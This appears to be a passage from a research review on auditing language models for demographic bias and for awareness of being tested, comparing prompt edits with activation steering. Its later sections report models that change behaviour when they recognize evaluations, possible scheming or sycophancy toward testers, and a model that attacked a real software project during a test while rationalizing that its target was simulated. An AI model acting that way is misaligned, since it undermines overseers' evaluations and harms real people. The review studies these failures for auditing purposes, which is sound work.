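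| Consider only a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Yet the first three partly reduced the differences between groups, and with the redacted copy neither race nor gender had a significant effect. Both findings can hold because an instruction can shift everyone's answers together. Suppose the blinded logit difference between "yes" and "no" is 0, which means a 50% chance of "yes" if no other answer is likely. If an instruction raises it to 5 for both Black and White applicants, an auditor who compares only the groups will see no racial gap and call the instruction a success, even though everyone's chance of "yes" has risen above 99%.

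Average gaps can also hide reversals. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 with no instruction, but favored women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender.

Christian and Mazor measured the total effect of removing the demographic text but did not compare it with the effect of a paraphrase that changes as many words but keeps race and gender. Part of the 1.34 and 3.85 may therefore come from wording changes such as replacing "she" with "they". The differences between groups are better evidence because those prompts share a template, and adding race and gender to a regression significantly improved its predictions for both models. An auditor should also add each instruction to the blinded prompts, because an extra sentence can change an answer even when the prompt contains no demographic information to ignore.

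They also let the models send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The models rarely did this unprompted, and when told to disregard race and gender, they did it in at most 35% of cases. Qwen's redacted prompts often still contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers instead supplied the blinded copy's answer, both models usually adopted it and no longer significantly favored any group. Blinding works for facts that someone can delete, but a résumé without a name may still suggest the applicant's race and gender by listing Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college.

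### Tests that change who the user is

The same method can test how a model responds to the person it is talking to. Christian and Mazor gave the models 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, and included both sides' accounts. They changed only which account the prompt presented as the user's, and averaged the results over both orders of the accounts. Labeling a position as the user's raised support for it by 16.1 logits in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. When they told GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favor, it became biased against the user by 5.9 logits.

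User demographics have subtler effects. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the first message of real chats with different stored names, covering 66 tasks, two genders, four races and six OpenAI models. A language model compared each pair of replies and judged whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Random sampling could produce such a pair or its reverse equally easily, so they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones.

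By this measure, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall. The rate was highest for requests to write a story, at above 2% in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% in the other models. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality. They also compared four models before and after the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, and found biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterward.

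The results measure the total effect of a stored name on the first reply. The method can't measure effects on later replies, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. It also holds the message constant, so it can't detect bias triggered by topics or writing styles that are more common in one group. The results for race are less reliable because the judging model's ratings agreed less well with human ratings for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes.

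One of their examples shows why a paraphrase baseline would help here too. A user asks for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's interpretation varied with the user's name, but the difference between names disappeared when they changed "5" to "some".

### Steering the model's picture of the user

None of these prompt tests shows whether the model forms an impression of the user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for such an impression in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user first introduces themselves, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or social class, and then asks six rounds of questions about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some conversations use neutral items such as bread,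 and others use stereotyped ones such as miso soup for an Asian user.

They trained linear probes on the introductions alone, with an extra class for "no information". To get a reading later in the conversation, they inserted a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and applied the probe to the resulting activation. The training data therefore excluded the stereotyped topics, which is an advantage over training probes on conversations where user identity and those topics occur together.

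When the user had not stated a race, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% on neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When the user then asked directly about their own demographics, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. An audit that relied only on those answers would therefore have missed the change in the probe's classifications.

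For several racial groups and for non-binary users, Gemma's probe predicted the group stereotypically associated with the conversation's topics more often than the group the user had stated. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. The stated group then became the model's most likely completion of the inserted sentence in more than 77% of conversations, and the models mentioned that group more often in their answers.

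Steering toward "no information" mostly failed. It sometimes made the stereotyped group a less likely completion, but answers to questions such as which films represent "people from my background" mentioned that group even more often. This is probably because the probe learned "no information" from short greetings, so its weights could point toward the start of a conversation instead of a user of unknown race. Canby and colleagues found a similar weakness in edits that remove an attribute instead of setting it.

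These experiments estimate how the output responds to a chosen intervention on the activations, not how much of the effect of mentioning miso soup passes through the model's representation of the user. A strong enough intervention toward "Asian" could raise the probability of that word in any context, and at high strengths the models did answer with only the group's name. The obvious missing controls are random directions and tests of selectivity.

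The probe readings also need checking. The age probes for Gemma and Llama drifted toward "child" during neutral conversations, though nothing in the text suggested that the user was a child. Perfect accuracy on introductions evidently doesn't guarantee sensible readings six rounds later. An auditor should also test a conversation in which the user says that a neighbor is Asian. If the probe still labels the user Asian, it is detecting a mention of race rather than the model's attribution of a race to the user.

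### Activation contrasts and movie recommendations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to connect such internal changes to the model's recommendations. They used GPT-4o to write 50 scenarios, each with a neutral dialogue and versions that hint at one of three races, two genders or four age groups. In the versions with hints, each of the user's five turns contains one, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games. The topics of the assistant's turns stay the same across versions. Every dialogue ends with a request for five movies.

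Yan and colleagues measured how hints about a user's identity changed the movie recommendations of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the plot summaries of the recommended movies by meaning, and had GPT-4o count how many of the five movies it associated with the hinted group. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, but hints that the user was White did not change any model's recommendations.

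For each pair of dialogues, they then computed

contrast size = ‖activation after cued dialogue − activation after neutral dialogue‖ / ‖activation for the movie request alone‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They took the activations at the last token and averaged the result over layers that patching had identified as important. Across the 50 scenarios, this number correlated with the change in plot summaries at up to 0.87 (for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B). For Black cues the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models, and for White cues it never exceeded 0.34.

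The correlation is limited evidence about identity because it uses the length of the activation change and ignores its direction. A change toward "Black user" and an equally long change toward "holiday traditions" count the same. Any hint that changes the activation a lot at layers chosen for their influence on the output should also tend to change the output a lot. There is no comparison with equally specific hints that have no demographic association, such as chess tournaments or beekeeping. If those hints produce the same correlation, the contrast measures how much the context changed.

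Combining hints about two attributes produced a shift 28 to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. Yan and colleagues interpret this as an interaction in the model's behavior, but without a paraphrase baseline they cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that the sum counts the effect of changing the dialogue twice. Suppose that any change to the dialogue moves the recommendations by 0.12 and that each attribute adds 0.08. Each hint alone then produces a shift of 0.20, for a sum of 0.40, but the two together produce only 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.28. That is 30% below the sum, although the attributes' own effects add up exactly. The list also has only five places, which could limit the combined shift.

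For the intervention, they averaged the contrasts for an attribute into one direction v of length one, removed the part it shared with the other attribute's direction, and edited the activation h:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v.

With α = 1, this deletes the component along v. But several of the strongest results use α = 5, which leaves −4 times the original component, a large push in the opposite direction that could easily take the activations off-manifold. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points at α = 5, so the models remained usable, but that doesn't show that they produced their recommendations in the normal way.

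Editing the race direction at α = 5 lowered Qwen3-8B's share of race-associated movies by 0.128 when the dialogue also hinted at age. Editing a random direction changed the share by 0.001. This difference is good evidence that the choice of direction matters.

Removing one attribute without affecting the other proved much harder. The targeted content fell significantly in seven of 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target, and the other attribute's content stayed the same in only three of those seven. The best case was Mistral-7B, where editing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated movies by 0.169 and changed the share of race-associated ones by 0.004. In Qwen3-8B, editing race lowered race-associated content by 0.130 and age-associated content by 0.104. Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still detect the attribute afterward, so it is unknown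 whether the edit removed it completely. The edit may also remove useful content, such as suitable recommendations for a child.

### Identity or topic

A cued dialogue differs from a neutral one in topic as well as in the identity it suggests. A model may recommend movies about Black culture to someone who mentions Kwanzaa because it infers that the user is Black, or because the conversation was about Kwanzaa. Keeping the assistant's topics fixed doesn't remove the difference in what the user talks about. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

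One of their results suggests that much of the raw contrast is specific to the dialogue. They tried to rebuild each two-attribute contrast as a weighted sum of the two single-attribute contrasts from the same scenario. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the average fit was 0.65. It fell to about 0.10 when they used single-attribute contrasts from a different scenario with the same demographic cues. If the contrasts mainly encoded "this user is Black", those from another scenario should have worked nearly as well. Averaging over scenarios, as they did for the intervention, removes much of this dialogue-specific content, but it would not remove themes that recur across a group's cues, such as its holidays and foods.

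In their later study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of conversation mattered far more than the user's group. Salary recommendations from Gemma 3 12B differed by an average of $1,494 between two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic. The average difference rose to $1,508 when the users' groups differed and to $1,678 when their topics differed. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer users' demographics from their conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

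This is consistent with the strong probe readings from the template conversations, because those put six stereotyped items into a few short turns and real users seldom talk that way. But it means an auditor shouldn't assume that an identity direction found in synthetic dialogues explains differences between real users.

An auditor could also adapt the template conversations to separate identity from topic. In one set of dialogues, a teacher who says she is White would ask about Kwanzaa for a lesson plan, and in the other, a teacher who says she is Black would make the same request. The difference between the model's activations on the two sets would give a direction for stated race with the topic held constant. Patching that direction into neutral dialogues would show whether the stated identity changes the recommendations when nobody mentions Kwanzaa. The auditor should do the same with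 a direction for the topic, found by varying what the teacher asks about while keeping her stated race the same. If only the topic direction reproduces the original shift, editing the model's representation of race would leave most of that shift in place.

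## Audits of testing versus deployment

An auditor can write in a prompt that a user is Black or that an applicant is called Lakesha, and nothing else in the prompt will contradict it. The claim "This is a real deployment" is harder to make convincing, because the rest of the prompt may still look like a test. Real customers also rarely tell a model that they are real, so the claim itself may suggest a test.

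Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, measured how well this kind of reassurance works. They showed several models a piece of writing and asked whether the interaction was an evaluation. Even when told in the system prompt (their standing instructions) that they were deployed, the models gave a 15 to 55% probability that it was an evaluation. Writing in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the probability by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. Asking about evaluation may itself have made the models more suspicious, but it can't explain the difference between the two styles, since the question was the same for both.

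Models have good reasons not to rely on such statements. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

A model can also recognize a fairness audit as a test. If it then takes more care to treat applicants equally, it may show no racial gap in the audit but a large one when a real employer uses it. Changing the applicant's name won't reveal this, because both prompts in the pair look equally like a test. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps once they added details about a real employer, as one would expect if bare résumés look like tests. But the details also changed the job and the hiring standard, so test recognition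 is only one possible explanation.

An auditor can instead make the whole setting realistic, which avoids the need for reassurance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment. But such a setup differs from an obvious test in many ways, so an auditor who compares the two can't attribute the difference in behavior to recognition of the test alone.

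### Two sentences about the same fact

With most models, an auditor can't see whether the model believes a sentence in the prompt about its setting. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to reveal this by adding the symbol § to its answer when it recognizes an evaluation. They first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models follow this rule. They then trained it on edited examples so that it would stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning but keep the symbol in its answers.

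In the tests below, the system prompt always identified the model as an X100. Donnelly and colleagues then either steered the activations or added one of three sentences: "You are currently deployed for use by an enterprise customer," "You are not currently being evaluated," or "You are currently undergoing capability evaluation." The table gives the percentage of responses with the symbol on MMLU, BBH (a set of reasoning problems), HarmBench (harmful requests), and WildChat (real users' messages).

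| Condition | MMLU | BBH | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 99.7 | 63.2 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| "Deployed" | 98.3 | 61.0 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| "Not being evaluated" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Steered toward deployment | 90.6 | 37.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "Undergoing evaluation" | 99.9 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Steered toward evaluation | 99.9 | 62.6 | 40.8 | 37.5 |

An auditor might use either of the first two sentences to tell a model that it is not in a test. On MMLU, one lowers the rate by 1.4 points and the other by 99.6 points. An auditor who tried only one of them would conclude either that the setting hardly matters or that it determines almost everything, depending on which sentence they used.

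Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the "deployed" sentence is weak because it can be true even while the model is being tested. An enterprise customer may well test a model before using it, and a multiple-choice exam question is good evidence of such a test.

The strength of the other sentence is harder to interpret. The model learned a rule about adding a symbol when it is being evaluated, and "You are not currently being evaluated" negates that condition almost word for word. The sentence may work as an instruction to leave out the symbol, whatever the model infers from the exam question. An auditor could check this by implying the same thing in different words, such as by explaining that a student needs the answer for homework.

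The "undergoing evaluation" sentence has a similar problem. Some of the training examples contained it, so the large rise on HarmBench may partly reflect a learned response to those words. The sentence had little effect on tasks that looked unlike the training examples. In two agent benchmarks, the symbol appeared in only 6.3% and 0.4% of cases after the prompt announced an evaluation. Either the model didn't recognize the announcement or it recognized it without adding the symbol, so a missing symbol doesn't prove that the model failed to recognize a test.

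Sentences unrelated to evaluation can also change a model's behavior. On a multiple-choice safety benchmark, the symbol appeared in 0.5% of responses with no system prompt and in 18.9% when the prompt only identified the model as an X100. This change exceeds the effect of the "deployed" sentence on any dataset. It is unsurprising here because the synthetic documents had linked the name X100 to the symbol, but it shows why an auditor needs a neutral sentence as a baseline.

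Steering toward deployment had a larger effect than the "deployed" sentence on all four datasets. It had a smaller effect than the "not being evaluated" sentence on MMLU and BBH, and lowered the rate almost as much as that sentence did on HarmBench and WildChat. Whether prompting or steering appears more powerful therefore depends on which sentence the auditor chose and on the strength of the steering. At each of six layers, Donnelly and colleagues set that strength to 10% of the activation's length when steering toward evaluation and 12% when steering toward deployment.

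### A direction that steers but does not detect

The steering direction came from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a live user interaction" and "The following is a testing scenario". If this direction represents whether the model recognizes a test, an activation's position along it should predict whether the symbol will appear. Donnelly and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using activations from just before the model begins to reason. The median AUROC was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

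On BBH, one of the four datasets, the score was 0.931. However, every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The direction may have picked up a feature of the prompt's format that correlated with the symbol.

Other methods did somewhat better. The best of ten probes, derived from passages in which the original Qwen model wrote that it might be in a test, reached a median of 0.661. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into scores for words, reached 0.717, and an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. These are the best results among many variants, so they probably overstate how well the methods would do on new data. On one dataset of harmful requests with hints of a test, none of the three was clearly better than guessing.

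Adding the direction made the symbol far more common on HarmBench, so the direction can produce the symbol, but it may not be why the symbol normally appears. The 16 prompt pairs state the setting outright, whereas the model seems to recognize tests mostly from the form of the question. The trained model added the symbol 72.4% of the time when the original Qwen model's reasoning had called the prompt test-like, compared with 16.5% for other prompts. When the original had suspected that the user's purpose was to test it, the rate was 10.6%, compared with 23.7% otherwise.

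The model may therefore represent "this looks like an exam question" separately from "someone has told me I am being evaluated". Steering along the second representation could produce the symbol even if MMLU questions produce it through the first. To measure the mediated effect for MMLU, an auditor would have to take a candidate representation from a run on a similar question that did not look like a test, patch it into the MMLU run, and see whether the symbol disappeared.

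The model may have a readable representation of being tested despite the low scores. Donnelly and colleagues built all their detectors on the original Qwen model to keep the symbol from influencing them, and the later training may have changed how the model represents a test. But an auditor of a commercial model usually has no symbol to check a detector against, and would have even less reason to trust it.

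### When the model says the target is real but attacks anyway

A replay of a real incident shows another way a prompt edit can fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cybersecurity test that was supposed to involve only a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

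Mythos 5 had described the project's maintainer as simulated, so it may have attacked because it thought no real person was involved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. During long tasks, the model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions.

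This is a better prompt edit than a sentence in the system prompt, because the model receives the information as something it found out earlier. It also seemed to work, since after about four additions on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope when the researchers asked it separately about the attack. But it did not attack less often, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run.

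An auditor who checked the edit only by asking the model would have concluded that Mythos 5 accepted the maintainer as real and attacked regardless. That conclusion may be correct. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that the model engages in a kind of motivated reasoning, where its claims that the target is simulated serve to justify continuing the task. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants.

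Another possibility is that the model can answer a direct question correctly but doesn't use that information during a long task. Across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. These explanations are compatible, since a model that rarely considers the harm may also reason badly when it does.

A direct instruction had much more effect than the facts did. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%, but it is clearly lower than before. The model could therefore act on text in the summary. An auditor should keep factual edits and instructions separate, because an instruction can change behavior without changing what the model infers about its situation.

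Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues decline to attribute this drop to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models also recognized much more often that the scenarios were tests of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

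"Evaluation awareness" covers at least two inferences that could push behavior in opposite directions. A model has a reason to behave well if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but it may see less reason to hold back if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might attack less if it thought the consequences were real.

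### Changing test awareness inside the model

If newer models behave well only because they recognize the test, suppressing that recognition should make them behave worse. An activation intervention can test this without having to convince the model of anything. Anthropic did this with its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Baek and colleagues report that the model showed almost no misalignment in evaluations but often identified them as evaluations, and that it misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the related activations.

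That is evidence that recognizing tests contributed to the good results. The size of the increase would indicate how much, but Baek and colleagues give no figure. A small increase would suggest that most of the good behavior would continue outside a test, while a large one would mean the evaluations had been badly misleading. The increase also has to exceed what equally disruptive random vectors produce.

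Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, report results for three open models with 32 billion parameters each. They collected passages in which a model's reasoning mentioned that the user might be testing it, and trained probes to distinguish these from ordinary reasoning about the task, with 93 to 95% accuracy. They then found the 800 rows of feed-forward weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction, and added or subtracted a multiple of that direction. This changes the model's weights rather than its activations during a single run, but it has the same aim as activation intervention.

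The edits changed what the models wrote in their reasoning. On a set of harmful requests, 17.7% of QwQ-32B's responses mentioned a test before the edits. This share rose to 57.9% with the edit toward awareness and fell to 0.8% with the edit away from it.

The audit measured behavior with 150 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair named a real institution and the other an obviously invented one, such as requests to forge an academic transcript from Stanford University and from "Test University". The table shows how often each model complied.

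| Model and request | No edit | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real name | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ, invented name | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3, real name | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3, invented name | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, real name | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, invented name | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Without any edit to the weights, an invented university name in the request raised compliance by 73 to 93%. This prompt audit of the testing factor is confounded because a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist can do much less damage. The model may be responding to lower stakes rather than to signs of a test. Editing the weights avoids this problem because the request stays the same.

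Greater awareness of being tested raised compliance with harmful requests in all three models, though only slightly in Qwen3, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognize a test. This is likely because the edits changed both of the inferences described above. In QwQ, the edit toward awareness also raised the share of responses that treated the scenario as hypothetical from 32.0% to 71.2%. If that inference increases compliance more than the suspicion of a test reduces it, compliance will rise. Abdelnabi and Salem acknowledge that the two inferences often occur together, sometimes within a single sentence.

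Qwen3's results are stranger, because both edits raised compliance. For requests with real names, the edit away from awareness more than doubled it. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that hidden reasoning about tests had been suppressing harmful actions in the original model. That is plausible, but the edit may also have weakened the model's refusals for some other reason. Abdelnabi and Salem allowed strengths of up to 0.35 away from awareness and only up to 0.07 toward it, so that edit could have been five times as large as the other.

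The results also depend on which behavior is tested. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant changes when a language model judged whether the edited models had carried out the requests in HarmBench and in the original set. They suspect that the judge missed partial compliance in long answers. Either way, their evidence that test awareness changes behavior comes from one narrow kind of task.

### Steering toward a test or toward pleasing the tester

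A direction for test awareness can also encode other concepts, just as a race direction can encode class. Baek and colleagues examined two such concepts, scheming and sycophancy. A model that recognizes a test might behave differently because it is scheming, meaning that it hides its real goals to avoid being changed, or because it is sycophantic and tries to give AI researchers the result they seem to want.

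Researchers steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, with sparse-autoencoder features associated with sycophancy and scheming. They instructed the model to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) to its Python code if it suspected an evaluation. The only clue was whether the accompanying text resembled a researcher's writing or an ordinary user's. Steering with sycophancy features improved the model's score for detecting evaluations about as much as steering with scheming features.

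Baek and colleagues conclude that current methods can't distinguish the two explanations by looking inside the model. If so, an auditor who steers a model and sees its behavior change can't infer from the change that it was scheming. The features also may not have captured two distinct concepts. For each group, Baek and colleagues chose the ten features that were most active on a handful of prompts about questions such as "What would evaluators want?" or "What if I am caught?" Both questions involve someone observing the model, so the most active features may have represented being observed.

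The score has a weakness as well. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of researcher-style prompts that receive type hints with the share of type hints that appear on such prompts. With equal numbers of both styles, a model that adds type hints to every program scores

2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

A model that correctly flags half the researcher-style prompts and no others gets the same score. Steering could therefore appear to increase awareness when it only makes the model write more type hints. An auditor should report the rate of type hints separately for each style and include features unrelated to either concept.

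In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on choosing features, Baek and colleagues trained four models on sycophantic answers. Three became significantly better at detecting evaluations, with a weaker effect in the fourth. This supports a link between sycophancy and sensitivity to tests, but it doesn't show that steering toward "evaluation" makes a model more sycophantic, which is what an auditor most needs to know. The auditor could test this by checking whether the steered model agrees more often with a user's mistaken opinions on subjects unrelated to testing.

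### Evidence that awareness has little effect

Findings differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. By contrast, Baek and colleagues describe tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which removing a model's awareness of the evaluation reliably increased misbehavior.

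The results may differ because the models and behaviors differed. Detecting a test should matter little for a model's answers to factual questions, but it could well make the model avoid covert actions that its testers would disapprove of. The finding by Knecht and colleagues is therefore good evidence that mentioning a test does not always invalidate a result, but weaker evidence about the situations that most concern safety researchers.

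Editing the written reasoning may also leave the model's recognition of a test in place. Donnelly and colleagues trained their model to recognize tests without saying so, and it kept adding the symbol to nearly every MMLU answer while its reasoning seldom mentioned a test. Something similar may happen in commercial models. When AISI asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, the detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

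The later question may have prompted Opus 4.6 to look for signs it had previously ignored, so those figures don't prove that it recognized the tests while it was working. But they do mean an auditor can't assume that a model is unaware of a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one. Removing a sentence from the reasoning measures only the effect of that sentence, so to measure the effect of unspoken recognition, the auditor has to change the activations and allow for the chance that the model detects the steering.

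## Reading disagreements and choosing a design

An auditor who uses both methods will often get results that don't match. When Donnelly and colleagues used a sentence and a steering vector to suggest the same thing to one model, the two changed its behavior by very different amounts. Before looking for another explanation, the auditor should check that neither result comes from a fault in the test.

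One such fault is a badly made prompt pair, a particular risk when another language model writes the edits. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of whether models' explanations match their behavior, used such edits. A manual check of 100 found only one incoherent text, but a few edits changed the attribute in one part of a question but not another, and a few also changed something other than the attribute.

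The table lists the main threats to an audit's validity.

| Threat | In a prompt audit | In an activation audit | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound treatment | A name signals class as well as race | The race direction also encodes class | Vary class separately, in the text and along its own direction |
| Sensitivity to any change | Rewording changes as many answers | Any large push changes answers | Matched paraphrases; many random directions |
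| Incomplete change | A pronoun stays behind, or the model doesn't recognize the cue | Other tokens or layers keep the old value | Ask the model about the attribute; use held-out probes |
| Side effects | The edit alters a qualification | The edit alters the represented work experience | Compare the texts; question the edited model about unrelated facts |
| Unnatural state | Nobody would write the edited résumé | The activation is off-manifold | Clamp later layers to their natural ranges |
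| Selection | The auditor reports the cue with the largest gap | A search picks the subspace that changes the answer most | Test the chosen cue or subspace on new examples |
| Cancellation | Gains and losses average to zero | Same | Report signed and unsigned changes |
| Poor transfer | Another cue or employer gives a different gap | The direction fails in a new format | Repeat in the new setting, with a whole-activation patch |
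| Detection | The prompt looks like a test | The model notices the edit | Use realistic prompts and edits of natural size |
| Software error | The edited text never reaches the model | The edit runs at the wrong layer | Log the exact input; run an edit with a known effect |

The checks for software errors and for sensitivity to any change take little work, and either can invalidate all the other results, so it makes sense to run them first.

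### Both methods find an effect

When a name swap and an activation patch both change the output, the simplest explanation is that the model infers the attribute and acts on it. But if the auditor trained the subspace to reproduce the effect of a name swap, the agreement is largely a result of that training. The name and the direction can also share a confound such as social class, in which case both tests detect class. Or the two effects may be unrelated, because the name affects the output through its wording and the patch affects it through a pathway that ordinary text never activates.

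To find out whether the two results are related, the auditor can neutralize the direction in both runs of each prompt pair. If this shrinks the gap between the names, and equally disruptive random edits don't, the name affected the output at least partly through that direction. If the gap stays the same, the agreement was probably a coincidence. To test for class, the auditor needs a second cue with different class associations, such as colleges matched for prestige, and a separate class direction.

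### Neither method finds an effect

When an audit finds no effect, the model may not depend on the attribute, or the audit may have been too small or too unrealistic to show that it does. The confidence interval is the first thing to check. An interval of −1 to +1 percentage points rules out any large average gap, while one of −8 to +8 rules out very little. The auditor should also show that the same materials can produce an effect, for example by asking the model directly for the applicant's race.

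*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) provides another kind of control. The researchers specified how applicants' traits influence one another and had a language model write résumés from those traits. They then changed one trait, such as race, let the change spread to the traits it influences, and generated a new résumé. Models fine-tuned on this data could track the effects built into it, but GPT-4o responded very little to demographic traits. Weak test materials probably don't explain GPT-4o's result, because the same method revealed effects in other models.

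A null result from an activation edit may hold only for the kind of request tested. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) steered models against their own opinions. The steering reversed their replies to hypothetical questions but did not change their position when the prompt told them which side to argue. Similarly, a race direction could have no effect on a yes-or-no interview question and still affect a written reference, so the auditor should test more than one kind of request.

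### Only the prompt edit has an effect

There are three main explanations for this result:

- The model is reacting to the wording. A matched paraphrase, or a swap between two names from the same group, should then produce a similar effect.
- The model does represent the attribute, but the auditor's direction missed it. Patching the whole activation should then reproduce the effect, and so should a new direction fitted in the same prompt format.
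- The cue affects the answer without the model ever encoding the attribute as a category, as may happen with OLMo-2 and dialect. Patching the whole activation will reproduce this effect too, so that test can't distinguish it from a missed representation.

The auditor can separate the last two explanations by varying dialect and stated race independently. This takes four versions of each request, written in African American Vernacular English or standard English, from a user who says they are Black or White. If the dialect gap is the same whichever race the user states, an inference about race probably isn't causing it. The auditor should also confirm that the model registers the stated race, since otherwise the statement changes nothing.

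Interactions can also hide a mediated effect, as in Pearl's aspirin example. Running the new text with the representation held at its old value would reveal that effect.

### Only the activation edit has an effect

This result can be real if two effects of the name cancel out. Suppose the race representation lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 5 points, and some other feature of the name raises it by 5. The patch will then show a gap that the prompt pair does not. To check this, the auditor can run the Black-name text with the race value from the White-name run. The chance of an interview should then be 5 points higher than for the unpatched White-name text. Alternatively, the model may use race when the text signals it clearly, but the name was too weak a signal. A clearer cue should then produce a gap.

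The edit may also be far larger than any change that text produces. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish, starting from prompts whose scrambled examples no longer demonstrated the task. For comparison, they patched in the activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. Steering had 54% of the effect of patching in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical change in activations between the scrambled and correct prompts. When the vectors were scaled down to the length of that typical change, steering had almost no effect.

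Yan and colleagues found a similar contrast with movie recommendations. In Qwen3-8B, editing a demographic direction shifted the recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as telling the model to ignore demographics. Those edits used the highest strength tested (α = 5), so the comparison shows how much editing the direction can change the recommendations, not how much the model normally relies on it.

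Even an edit of natural size might push the model toward "no" without changing its representation of the applicant. Shih and colleagues ruled out this kind of effect in a task where a model tracks a state through a series of moves. When they edited the stored state, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had changed the state the model was using rather than forcing a fixed answer.

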